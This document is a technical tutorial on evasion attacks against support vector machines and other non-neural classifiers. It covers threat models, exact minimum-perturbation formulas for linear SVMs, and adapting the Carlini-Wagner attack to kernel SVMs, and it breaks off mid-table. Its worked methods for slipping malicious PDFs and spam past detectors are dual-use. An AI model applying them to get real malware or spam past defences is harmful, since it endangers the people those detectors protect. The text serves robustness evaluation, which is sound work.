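# Evasion attacks on support vector machines and other non-neural classifiers with handcrafted features

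## What an evasion attack on a non-neural classifier is and how it is measured

An evasion attack changes an input at test time, after training has finished, so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. The change is often small, such as a few extra words in a spam email or faint noise on a photograph. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Much of the work since 2014 deals with neural networks, but evasion attacks also work on support vector machines (SVMs), decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Many of these classifiers take handcrafted features as input instead of the raw image or file. These features are measurements that people designed, such as keyword counts or histograms of edge directions. The extra step of computing them affects how one attacks the classifier and how one measures the result.

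### From raw input to label

In the typical pipeline, a feature extractor, which is a fixed rule $\phi$, turns the raw input $x$ into a vector of numbers $z=\phi(x)$. A classifier learned from labelled examples then turns $z$ into a real-valued score, and the score into a label. The raw inputs make up the input space, and the vectors $z$ make up the feature space.

A pedestrian detector, for example, takes a window of pixels as input and often uses the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) as its features. The extractor computes an edge direction and strength at each pixel from differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. It then divides the window into small cells, builds a histogram of edge directions in each cell, rescales the histograms by the contrast of the surrounding block, and joins them into one vector. Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for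 Human Detection*, fed these vectors to a linear SVM and reported near-perfect separation on the original MIT pedestrian database.

Local binary patterns (LBP) describe texture instead. Ojala, Pietikäinen and Mäenpää, in *Multiresolution Gray Scale and Rotation Invariant Texture Classification with Local Binary Patterns*, compare the grey value $g_c$ of each pixel with the values $g_0,\dots,g_{P-1}$ of $P$ neighbours on a circle around it. A neighbour at least as bright as the centre contributes a 1 and a darker one a 0, which gives the code

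$$\mathrm{LBP}=\sum_{p=0}^{P-1}s(g_p-g_c)\,2^p,\qquad s(u)=1\text{ if }u\ge 0,\text{ else }0.$$

Eight neighbours allow 256 codes, and the feature vector is the histogram of codes over the image. A rotation-invariant version merges the codes into ten. The codes depend only on the order of the grey values, so brightening the whole image does not change them. This does not make the features robust to an attacker. In a perfectly flat patch, for example, all eight bits are 1 and the code is 255, but darkening the neighbour whose bit is worth 128 by a single grey level drops the code to 127.

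The pipeline can be much simpler for malware. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked malicious-PDF detectors whose features are the counts of about 100 keywords in the file. An attacker can raise the /Comment count by inserting comments, so it is easy to turn a desired feature vector back into a real file. This step is hard with HOG because the attacker has to find pixels that produce the desired histograms, and there may be none.

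### The classifiers

A linear SVM computes the score $g(z)=w\cdot z+b$, with one learned weight per feature plus an offset, and the sign of the score is the label. Training picks the boundary with the widest gap, or margin, to the nearest training points, while tolerating some violations. In the notation of Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, it solves

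$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\,w\cdot w+C\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0,$$

where $y_i=\pm1$ is the label of training example $i$, $\xi_i$ is the amount by which that example violates the margin, and $C$ sets the price of violations. The margin is tempting as a ready-made measure of robustness. But it is the distance from the boundary to the training points, in feature space. It is not the distance for a particular test input, and it is not in pixels.

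A kernel SVM replaces the dot product with a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. The score becomes a weighted sum of similarities to training points:

$$g(z)=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i\,k(z,z_i)+b.$$

Many of the weights $\alpha_i$ are zero, and the training points with nonzero weights are the support vectors. A popular choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(z,z')=\exp(-\gamma\|z-z'\|^2)$. Here similarity fades with distance, faster for larger $\gamma$, and the boundary can curve around clusters of points. Far from every support vector all the terms vanish and the score flattens out at $b$. (Mathematically a kernel SVM is still a linear SVM in an implicit space of higher dimension. Textbooks call that a feature space as well, but it is different from the space of extracted features $z$.)

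A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, each on one feature, until it reaches a leaf that holds a label or a number. Single trees tend to be inaccurate, so practitioners combine them into ensembles. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and takes their vote. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the sum of the previous ones, and sums their leaf values to get the score. Training a k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier involves little more than storing the labelled examples. The classifier gives a new input the majority label among the $k$ closest examples.

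The main difference for an attacker is that SVMs with smooth kernels have a score whose slope the attacker can follow, while the output of trees and k-NN stays constant over whole regions and then jumps. In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) point out that trees and forests require either a more complex attack or a differentiable surrogate, a substitute model on which the attacker crafts the examples.

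### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Any measurement of robustness is relative to some attacker, whom Biggio and Roli describe by goal, knowledge and capability.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Biggio and Roli call these "error-generic" and "error-specific" and use "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users, so the meaning of "targeted" depends on the paper. With two classes, the distinction between any wrong label and a particular one disappears. In detection tasks, the attacker wants only one kind of error. A spammer, for example, wants spam to pass as legitimate mail.

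An attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, which is the worst case. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Surveys often add a "gray-box" attacker in between, who knows the features and the type of classifier but has to train a surrogate on similar data. Every attacker needs at least some idea of what the features are. Biggio and Roli give the example of padding a malicious program with code that never runs, which achieves nothing against a detector whose features come from the program's behaviour. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm, since a defence that depends on keeping them secret fails once they become known. That seems right for handcrafted features in particular, because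 many of them come from published papers.

In an evasion attack, the attacker can alter only test inputs. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack called poisoning. The domain further limits what the attacker can change. Pixel values must stay within their range. Objects are easy to add to a PDF file but hard to remove without corrupting it, so the attacker can increase keyword counts but not decrease them.

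### Two optimisation problems

Let a classifier compute a score $f_j$ for each class $j$ and choose the highest. For an input $x$ with true label $y$ and a perturbation $\delta$, define

$$L(x+\delta,y)=f_y(x+\delta)-\max_{j\neq y}f_j(x+\delta),$$

the lead of the true class over its closest rival. A negative value means a misclassification. For a two-class SVM with $y=\pm1$, one can simply take $L=y\,g(\phi(x+\delta))$.

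A minimum-norm attack tries to solve the following problem, here as Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, write it:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(x+\delta,y)<0,\ \ x+\delta\in[0,1]^d,$$

where $d$ is the number of input values, such as pixels. This answers the question of how far the input is from the nearest mistake, and the result is one distance per input.

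A fixed-budget attack swaps the objective and the constraint:

$$\min_\delta\ L(x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\ \ x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

The question now is whether an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can cause a mistake on this input, and how confident a mistake.

Researchers have disagreed about whether to run fixed-budget or minimum-norm attacks. In the 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues argued for a fixed budget because a defender can catch a sample that barely crosses the boundary by slightly moving the decision threshold, so a sensible attacker aims for a confident error. Biggio and Roli repeat this argument and add that confident examples transfer better to other models. They also object that minimally perturbed examples give guarantees only against an average level of perturbation. Yet Pintor and colleagues, who include both Biggio and Roli, prefer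 minimum-norm attacks for evaluation because a single run gives the accuracy at every budget, while a fixed-budget attack must be rerun for each $\varepsilon$.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Against a known, fixed model, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ succeeds on exactly those inputs whose minimum distance is at most $\varepsilon$, so both attacks, if solved perfectly, give the same accuracy at each budget. The objection about averages applies only to a paper that reports the mean distance without the distance for each input. The choice of attack affects the results when the attacker works from a surrogate or the defender can move the threshold, because an example that barely fools one model may well not fool a slightly different one.

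Attacks rarely find the optimal solution, however, because for most classifiers other than the linear SVM, $L$ is not a convex function of $\delta$, and a search can get stuck at a poor local solution. The distance an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and accuracy under that attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so a weak attack overstates the classifier's robustness.

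### Distances, rates and curves

The subscript $p$ specifies the norm. $L_0$ counts the changed values, $L_1$ adds up the absolute changes, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length, and $L_\infty$ is the largest single change. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the $L_2$ norm divided by $\sqrt d$, which gives a typical change per value. The table shows these measures for two perturbations of a 28 × 28 grey-scale image, which has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1.

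| Measure | One pixel turned from black to white | Every pixel changed by 1/28 |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 1 | 784 |
| $L_1$ | 1 | 28 |
| $L_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $L_\infty$ | 1 | 0.036 |
| RMSE | 0.036 | 0.036 |

These two perturbations have the same $L_2$ and the same RMSE, although one is a conspicuous dot and the other a faint haze. The two measures treat image size differently. An $L_2$ distortion of 1.5 on the small image is an RMSE of 0.054, or about 14 grey levels out of 255 per pixel. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the same $L_2$ distortion is about one grey level. So $L_2$ figures from images of different sizes are not comparable, and RMSE figures are comparable only if both papers scale pixel values the same way.

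The meaning of a norm also depends on the space in which it is measured. In the PDF study, the $L_1$ distance is in feature space, where it is the number of added keywords. An $L_2$ distance between two HOG vectors has no such simple meaning and cannot be compared with a distance in pixel space.

The success rate is the share of attacked inputs, correctly classified beforehand, for which the attack changes the prediction as intended. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack at a given budget. For untargeted attacks the two are linked:

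$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\text{clean accuracy}\times\bigl(1-\text{success rate}(\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

Some papers define the success rate differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on neural networks, divides by all test inputs and counts those the model already gets wrong as successes. If a classifier has 90% clean accuracy and an attack flips half of the inputs it got right, the success rate is 50% when measured only on those inputs and 55% by the *AttackBench* definition. Robust accuracy is 45% either way. The gap between the two success rates is much wider for a classifier with low clean accuracy.

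Robust accuracy at a single budget can mislead, so it is better to plot it against $\varepsilon$. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. Biggio and Roli sketch two classifiers whose curves cross, so the one that is more accurate on clean data becomes the less accurate one under larger perturbations. For detectors, the evaluation must also account for false alarms, because a detector can catch every attack by flagging everything. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues therefore fixed the share of harmless files flagged by mistake at 0.5% and plotted the share of malicious files missed against the number of added keywords.

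The accuracy of the curve depends on the attack used to estimate it. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. They also found five programming errors. They recommend running many attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each input, which brings the estimate closer to the true curve. They tested this on neural networks, but the method doesn't require one.

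### From spam filters to nonlinear SVMs

Neither of the two optimisation problems requires a neural network, and researchers were solving a version of the minimum-norm problem ten years before the date often given for the discovery of adversarial examples, around 2014. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied a naive Bayes spam filter, which adds up one piece of evidence per word and is therefore a linear classifier, and computed the lowest-cost changes that would get each spam message past it. With unaltered mail, the filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated the added words, which reduced the misses from 481 to 93. However, its design assumed exact knowledge of the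 spammer's costs, which a real defender would not have.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter completely. Their attacker could only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, one with naive Bayes and one with maximum entropy (another name for logistic regression). Using a list of 23,000 English words, their algorithm disguised a spam message with a median of 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. This took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy, which a mail provider might notice. With a list of only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000 queries, but the algorithm had to change a few more words. These medians leave out the runs in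 which the algorithm could not get started, 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. Distances measured only over successful runs make an attack look more effective than it is, so they should be read together with the failure rate.

Nonlinear classifiers can also be evaded, although an early test suggested they might be resistant. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a PDF malware detector that used an RBF-kernel SVM, and their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files through. They suspected that the kernel's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli instead attribute the result to the attack, which suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. In the same year Šrndić and Laskov joined Biggio and colleagues in an attack that follows the gradient of the SVM's score. It almost always evaded the linear SVM after adding 5 to 10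 keywords. The RBF SVM took more added keywords to evade. Attacks that used a surrogate trained on just 100 files worked nearly as well as those with full knowledge of the target.

A neural network looked the most robust of the classifiers in those experiments. Its score was almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient search stopped after a few steps for most malicious files. The attack evaded the network far more often when it also steered towards files resembling known legitimate ones. Later researchers called this gradient masking, where the gradient is useless to the attacker even though small successful perturbations exist.

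Also in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues posted online the first adversarial examples for deep image-recognition networks, which they published in 2014. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to see what the networks had learned, not to study security. The group looked for the smallest image change that would alter the label and expected it to be a visible change to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible.

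## Finding the smallest perturbation for a linear SVM

For a linear SVM, a short formula gives the smallest perturbation, so no search is needed. The same formula works for any classifier with a linear score, such as logistic regression or the naive Bayes spam filters that Dalvi and colleagues attacked.

Let $x$ be the vector that the SVM receives, whether it holds raw pixels or extracted features. The formula measures distance in the units of $x$. Many pipelines standardise each feature before passing it to the SVM. In that case, using the same score but dividing each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives the distance in the original units.

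### The L2 distance

Take an SVM with two features, weights $w=(3,4)$ and offset $b=-5$, and the input $x=(3,2)$. The score is $9+8-5=12$, so the SVM assigns the positive class. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by exactly $w\cdot\delta$, wherever $x$ lies, and the attacker needs this change to be $-12$ to reach the boundary. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $|w\cdot\delta|$ is at most $\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$. Since $\|w\|_2=5$, no perturbation shorter than $12/5=2.4$ can reach the boundary. A perturbation of exactly that length does reach it if it points straight against $w$:

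$$\delta=-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w=-\frac{12}{25}(3,4)=(-1.44,-1.92),\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}=2.4.$$

This projects the input onto the boundary at a right angle. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) attacks neural networks by repeating the projection on successive linear approximations of the network.

The altered input $(1.56, 0.08)$ has a score of zero, so it is on the boundary but has not crossed it. DeepFool therefore lengthens the final perturbation by 2%, which here gives a distance of 2.448 and a score of $-0.24$. *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations* (Su, Li and Cui, 2022) instead adds a small constant to the score in the formula.

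Su and colleagues applied the formula to two image tasks. For an SVM that separates handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 grey-scale digits, the average perturbation had an L2 norm of 1.74. For one that separates dogs from trucks in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs, it was 0.13. These norms correspond to a root-mean-square change per pixel value of about 16 levels out of 255 for the digits and 0.6 for the photographs. Su and colleagues link the difference to the larger number of features in CIFAR-10, but dogs and trucks may also be closer together than zeros and ones. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that when the means of two classes are close together, any linear classifier with a low error rate has small adversarial distances.

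Adding random noise to the inputs is a poor substitute for this calculation. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that, up to constant factors, random noise must be $\sqrt d$ times as long as the smallest L2 perturbation to have a fixed chance of changing the label. For an image with 784 pixels, $\sqrt d$ is 28.

### The other norms

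For other norms, Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy-Schwarz. It says that $|w\cdot\delta|\le\|w\|_q\|\delta\|_p$ whenever $1/p+1/q=1$, and the same argument then gives

$$\min\|\delta\|_p=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

The norm $\|w\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. An evaluator who wants the L∞ distance must therefore divide by the L1 norm of the weights, and it is easy to use the L∞ norm by mistake. Mangasarian (1997) gave a closed-form projection for an arbitrary norm in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* and used it to fit a separating plane to data.

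| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of $w=(3,4)$ | A smallest perturbation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest weight: 4 | (0, −3) | 3 |
| L2 | Euclidean length: 5 | (−1.44, −1.92) | 2.4 |
| L∞ | sum of the weights' sizes: 7 | (−12/7, −12/7) | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 |

The L1 attack changes only the feature with the largest weight, because a unit of change has the most effect there. The L2 attack changes every feature with a nonzero weight, in proportion to that weight. The L∞ attack changes all of these features by the same amount. On an image, an L1 attack therefore alters a few pixels strongly, while an L2 attack alters many pixels, most of them slightly. The norm should reflect what the attacker can do. For example, L1 is a closer fit for an attacker who needs to add as few words as possible to an email.

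The three distances are not on a common scale, so the L∞ distance of 1.71 does not mean that the SVM is weaker against L∞ attacks than against L1 attacks. There can also be more than one smallest perturbation. If both weights were 4, an L1 attacker could change either feature or split the change between them. Anyone checking an L1 or L∞ attack should therefore compare distances, not the perturbations themselves.

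Robust accuracy for a linear SVM follows without any attack. If the features have no limits, an input with label $y$ withstands every perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ when

$$y\,(w\cdot x+b)>\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q,$$

and the share of test inputs that satisfy this is the exact robust accuracy. With a budget of 2, the worst L2 attack on the example lowers the score from 12 to 2 and fails, while the worst L∞ attack lowers it to −2 and succeeds. (Some training methods put this same dual-norm term into the loss.)

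### Limits on the features

The formula ignores limits on the features. Suppose that the second feature may not fall below 1. It can then drop by only 1, which lowers the score by 4, and the first feature has to supply the other 8. It must fall by $8/3$, so the perturbation is $(-2.67,-1)$ and the L2 distance rises from 2.4 to

$$\sqrt{(8/3)^2+1^2}\approx 2.85.$$

In this example, the same perturbation is the smallest in the other two norms. The L1 distance rises from 3 to 3.67 and the L∞ distance from 1.71 to 2.67.

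The attack fails here if we just compute the unrestricted perturbation and clip the result to the allowed range, because the clipped point, $(1.56, 1)$, still has a score of 3.68. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that DeepFool clips in this way, and they use an exact projection instead.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived the exact solution for L1, L2 and L∞ when features have lower and upper limits. For L2 and a positive score, each feature moves by $-\lambda w_i$ or stops at its limit, and the algorithm finds the $\lambda$ at which the score reaches zero. In the example, $\lambda=8/9$, so the first feature moves by $-8/3$, while the second would move by $-3.56$ but stops at $-1$. For L1, the algorithm moves the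 feature with the largest weight to its limit before changing the next one. Sorting the features takes most of the computation in all three norms, so the calculation is fast even for large images.

Sometimes no solution exists. If the first feature also cannot fall below 1, the lowest score the attacker can reach is 2, at the corner $(1,1)$, so the input is robust at every budget. It should count as correctly classified in the robust accuracy, and an average distance that omits it without disclosure is too low.

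The MNIST average of 1.74 from Su and colleagues comes from the formula without limits on pixel values. Many MNIST pixels are exactly 0, and the formula lowers some of them below 0, so 1.74 is a lower bound on the average distance to a valid image.

### More than two classes

In a multiclass linear SVM, each class has its own linear score $f_j(x)=w_j\cdot x+b_j$. The boundary between the predicted class $c$ and a rival $j$ is the set of points where the two scores are equal, which is again a hyperplane, with $w_c-w_j$ in place of $w$. The attacker heads for the nearest of these hyperplanes:

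$$\min\|\delta\|_p=\min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\|w_c-w_j\|_q}.$$

The nearest class can have a lower score than the runner-up. Suppose the positive class in the example is A, with a score of 12, and the negative class is B, with a score fixed at 0. Add a third class C with the score $-5x_1-2x_2+16$, which is $-3$ at the input $(3,2)$. B is the runner-up, at a distance of 2.4. The gap between A and C is 15, and their weights differ by $(8,6)$, which has length 10, so C is only 1.5 away. An attack that only tries the runner-up would therefore overstate the SVM's robustness at this input by 60%. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes the score gap as a distance to cover and the norm of the weight difference as the speed at which the attacker covers it.

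The formula also applies to one-versus-rest SVMs, which learn a separate two-class SVM for each class, as long as the highest score decides the label. A common mistake is to divide a class's own score by the norm of its own weights. That gives the distance to the point where that score reaches zero, but the label may change well before or after that point. If the features have limits, the evaluator has to solve the restricted problem for every rival class and keep the smallest perturbation.

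### One perturbation for many inputs

Su and colleagues also looked for a universal perturbation, a single perturbation that works on many inputs. They measured it by its fooling rate, the share of all inputs whose prediction it changes. Unlike the success rate, the fooling rate includes inputs that the SVM already got wrong.

With two classes, a perturbation $r$ shifts every score by the same amount, $w\cdot r$. If it lowers the scores, it can turn positive predictions negative, but it can't turn any negative prediction positive. So one perturbation can only ever fool one of the two classes. If the SVM labels a share $\theta$ of the inputs positive, then

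$$\text{fooling rate}\le\max(\theta,\,1-\theta).$$

For instance, the perturbation $(-1.44,-1.92)$ lowers every score by 12, so it flips the positive inputs with scores below 12 and none of the negative ones.

In the experiment with zeros and ones, the fooling rate reached 53.66% at an L2 norm of 3. This was the highest rate the attack could reach, since ones make up the same share of the test set (1,135 of 2,115 images). For dogs and trucks, the rate was 52.93% at a norm of 0.5. Fooling rates for a two-class SVM are therefore easier to interpret when reported for each class separately.

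An attacker with a large budget reaches the ceiling by perturbing inputs in the direction that moves the more common class across the boundary. With a small budget, the better direction depends on how many inputs of each class lie close to the boundary, so both are worth trying.

With more than two classes, adding $r$ to an input raises the score of class $j$ by $w_j\cdot r$. Inputs already assigned to the class whose score rises most stay there, because no other class can overtake it. The fooling rate is therefore at most 1 minus the share of inputs in the rarest predicted class, or 90% for ten equally common classes. Su and colleagues try to reach this bound by perturbing inputs along the weight vector of the rarest class, and they call this solution approximate. Another class's score can rise more if its weight vector is longer and points in a similar direction. The fooling rate along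 the rarest class's weight vector is therefore only a lower bound on what the best universal perturbation could achieve.

### Limiting the number of changed features

A sparse attack limits the L0 count, the number of features changed, whereas an L1 attack only tends to keep it low. In *Difference of Convex programming in adversarial SVM*, Astorino, Gaudioso and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest L∞ perturbation of a linear SVM's input that changes at most $k$ features.

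The L0 count makes the problem harder because it is neither convex nor continuous. Each changed feature adds 1 to the count however far it moves, so the count's slope can't be used to choose which features to change. Trying every combination is impractical because there are more than $10^{17}$ ways to pick 30 features out of 60. Astorino and colleagues replace the count with a difference of two convex functions, the L1 norm minus the sum of the $k$ largest absolute changes. This difference is zero exactly when at most $k$ features change. They add it to the objective as a penalty and search for a minimum.

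For a linear SVM without limits on the features, however, the attacker only needs to sort the weights by absolute value. The attacker moves the features with the $k$ largest absolute weights by equal amounts, so the distance is the absolute score divided by the sum of those absolute weights. In the worked example, the distance is $12/4=3$ for one feature and $12/7$ for two. Sorting does not work when the score is nonlinear, because the effect of changing one feature then depends on the others.

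Astorino and colleagues report that an attacker needs larger changes when it can alter fewer features, which is true of their results overall. But on a breast-cancer dataset with ten features, the average size of the largest change, relative to the largest value in the sample, rose from 2.21 when the attacker could alter seven features to 2.60 when it could alter nine. The smallest possible change cannot grow when the attacker can alter more features, so their search missed it for some inputs. Their condition for evasion is also too weak, because it only requires the input to enter the margin, which begins at a score of 1 in absolute value, rather than cross the boundary at 0.

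### Checking an attack against the exact answer

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the minimum-norm problem has no closed-form solution for classifiers in general, and that current attack ensembles provide no evidence of how close they come to the optimum. The problem does have a closed-form solution for a linear SVM, which makes the linear SVM a good test for attack code.

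The evaluator trains a linear SVM on the same features and computes the exact distance for each test input within the allowed ranges. The evaluator then runs the attack and compares the two distances input by input, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. If the attack reports a distance below the exact one by more than rounding error, it is faulty and may have left the allowed range, measured a different norm, or worked on rescaled features. A distance well above the exact one means that the search stopped early or took badly sized steps.

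Any iterative attack should pass this test, but passing is little evidence that the attack works on harder classifiers. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the search never meets a flat region or a poor local solution. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied the idea to small neural networks. It started from examples found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, an iterative minimum-norm method, and used the verification program Reluplex to search for the provably smallest perturbation. Even on small networks, Reluplex ran out of time on some inputs. The linear SVM does not have this problem. For the input $(3,2)$, an L2 attack should return a perturbation of size about 2.4, or about 2.85 when the second feature may not fall below 1.

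## Building the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack for kernel SVMs

The boundary of a kernel SVM curves, so in general no formula gives the distance to it and the evaluator has to search. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced a widely used search method for neural networks. It needs only a score for each class and the gradients of those scores, and an SVM with a smooth kernel has both. As before, $x$ is the vector that the SVM receives.

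### The original attack

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that makes a network choose a particular wrong class $t$. An optimiser can't work with that condition directly, because the label stays constant and then jumps. They replace it with a penalty that shrinks as the input approaches class $t$:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Bigl(\max_{j\neq t}Z_j(x')-Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Bigr).$$

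Here $Z_j$ is the logit of class $j$, the network's raw score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the squared distance. Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties on MNIST digits. Every attack towards a random wrong class succeeded when the penalty used the gap between logits, but only 44% succeeded when it used the same gap between probabilities.

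Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this by writing the altered image as

$$x'=\tfrac12(\tanh v+1)$$

and searching over $v$, which can take any value. For a feature with limits $\ell$ and $u$, the equivalent is $\ell+(u-\ell)(\tanh v+1)/2$. The slope of $x'$ with respect to $v$ is $2x'(1-x')$, so a pixel that starts out almost black or white moves slowly at first. For a pixel at exactly 0 or 1, the starting value of $v$ would be infinite, which they avoid by making the factor ½ slightly larger. Clipping the image after each step worked about as well as the tanh. The average distance for random targets was 3.41 with clipping and 3.47 with the tanh, so an evaluator who finds the tanh awkward loses little by dropping it.

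The optimiser is Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions but took longer. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 Adam steps for each value of $c$, although 1,000 were usually enough to get close to the final result.

If $c$ is too small, the distance term dominates and the image never reaches class $t$. If $c$ is too large, the misclassification term dominates the first steps, which often leads to a needlessly large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore use 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. The smallest working $c$ gave a distance within 5% of that for the best $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. Since it is not always the best $c$, the attack should keep the closest successful example from any round.

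The last parameter, $\kappa$, controls how confident the misclassification is. The penalty keeps falling until the logit of $t$ exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$, so with $\kappa=0$ it stops falling as soon as $t$ has the highest logit. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and found that the share of adversarial examples that transferred between them rose with $\kappa$ and was close to 100% at about $\kappa=20$.

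Real images also have whole-number grey levels, so Carlini and Wagner round the result. If rounding undoes the misclassification, they change one pixel at a time by one level until the image is misclassified again. Rounding matters more for strong attacks because their perturbations are smaller and easier to round away.

### Replacing the logits with SVM scores

For a two-class SVM with score $g$ and true label $y=\pm1$, the problem becomes

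$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\max\bigl(y\,g(x+\delta)+\kappa,\ 0\bigr).$$

This differs from the original penalty only by a constant, which doesn't affect the solution. Some code represents a two-class SVM by a pair of scores, $g$ and $-g$. The gap between them is $2g$, so $\kappa$ has to double and $c$ has to halve to give the same attack.

A one-versus-rest SVM has a score $f_j$ for each class, and these take the place of the logits. The penalty for an untargeted attack is

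$$\max\Bigl(f_y(x')-\max_{j\neq y}f_j(x')+\kappa,\ 0\Bigr),$$

and for a targeted attack it is

$$\max\Bigl(\max_{j\neq t}f_j(x')-f_t(x')+\kappa,\ 0\Bigr).$$

Carlini and Wagner consider a single untargeted run faster but often less accurate than attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. In the three-class linear example, where class C is nearer than the runner-up B, the untargeted run finds C. It first moves towards B, but C's score overtakes B's after about 0.65 units and the search turns towards C. With other scores it could have reached B first, so attacking each class is safer when there are only a handful.

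One-versus-one SVMs are harder to attack. The SVC class in the Python library scikit-learn trains a separate SVM for every pair of classes, as scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* guide explains, which makes 45 SVMs for ten classes. Each SVM votes for one of its two classes. A vote count is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is no help. The attacker can use the pairwise scores instead. Let $g_{jt}$ be positive when class $j$ beats class $t$, and take the penalty

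$$\max\Bigl(\max_{j\neq t}g_{jt}(x')+\kappa,\ 0\Bigr).$$

When this reaches zero with a positive $\kappa$, class $t$ wins all its pairwise contests. Every other class has then lost at least one, so $t$ wins the vote. But $t$ can also win the vote with fewer victories, so the distance found may be too large. Checking the SVM's predicted label at every step and keeping the closest misclassified input fixes this. Ties also require checking the label, because SVC by default picks whichever tied class comes first, according to the parameter descriptions on OpenML, a repository of machine-learning experiments. Retraining the SVM as one-versus-rest would give smoother scores, but the attack would then measure a different classifier.

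The values of $\kappa$ that suit neural networks are usually too large for SVMs. SVM training places the edges of the margin at scores of 1 and −1. RBF kernel values lie between 0 and 1, so the score of an RBF SVM can't fall below $b$ minus the sum of the weights $\alpha_i$ of the negative support vectors. If $\kappa$ requires a lower score, the attack reports failure even on inputs it has already pushed across the boundary. For a two-class SVM, $\kappa=1$ is a sensible choice because it puts the altered input at the far edge of the margin. Another option is to set $\kappa$ to the typical score of clean inputs in the target class.

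Many libraries also convert SVM scores to probabilities by fitting a sigmoid (Platt scaling). The attack should use the raw scores, because a sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. At a score of 12, the slope of the standard sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-g})$ is about 0.000006, so the probability's gradient is about 160,000 times smaller than the score's. Carlini and Wagner found the same problem in networks trained with defensive distillation, which had seemed to stop earlier attacks. Distillation made the logits around 80 times larger, and the gradients of the probabilities became so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Their attack on the logits succeeded on every image. The fitted sigmoid can also cross 50% at a score other than zero, so an attack on the probability would target a different boundary from the one that decides the label.

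### The gradients

The gradient of the score is a weighted sum of kernel gradients, one for each support vector:

$$\nabla g(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i\,\nabla k(x,x_i).$$

Biggio and colleagues gave these formulas for the common kernels in their 2013 attack.

| Kernel | $k(x,x_i)$ | $\nabla k(x,x_i)$ |
|---|---|---|
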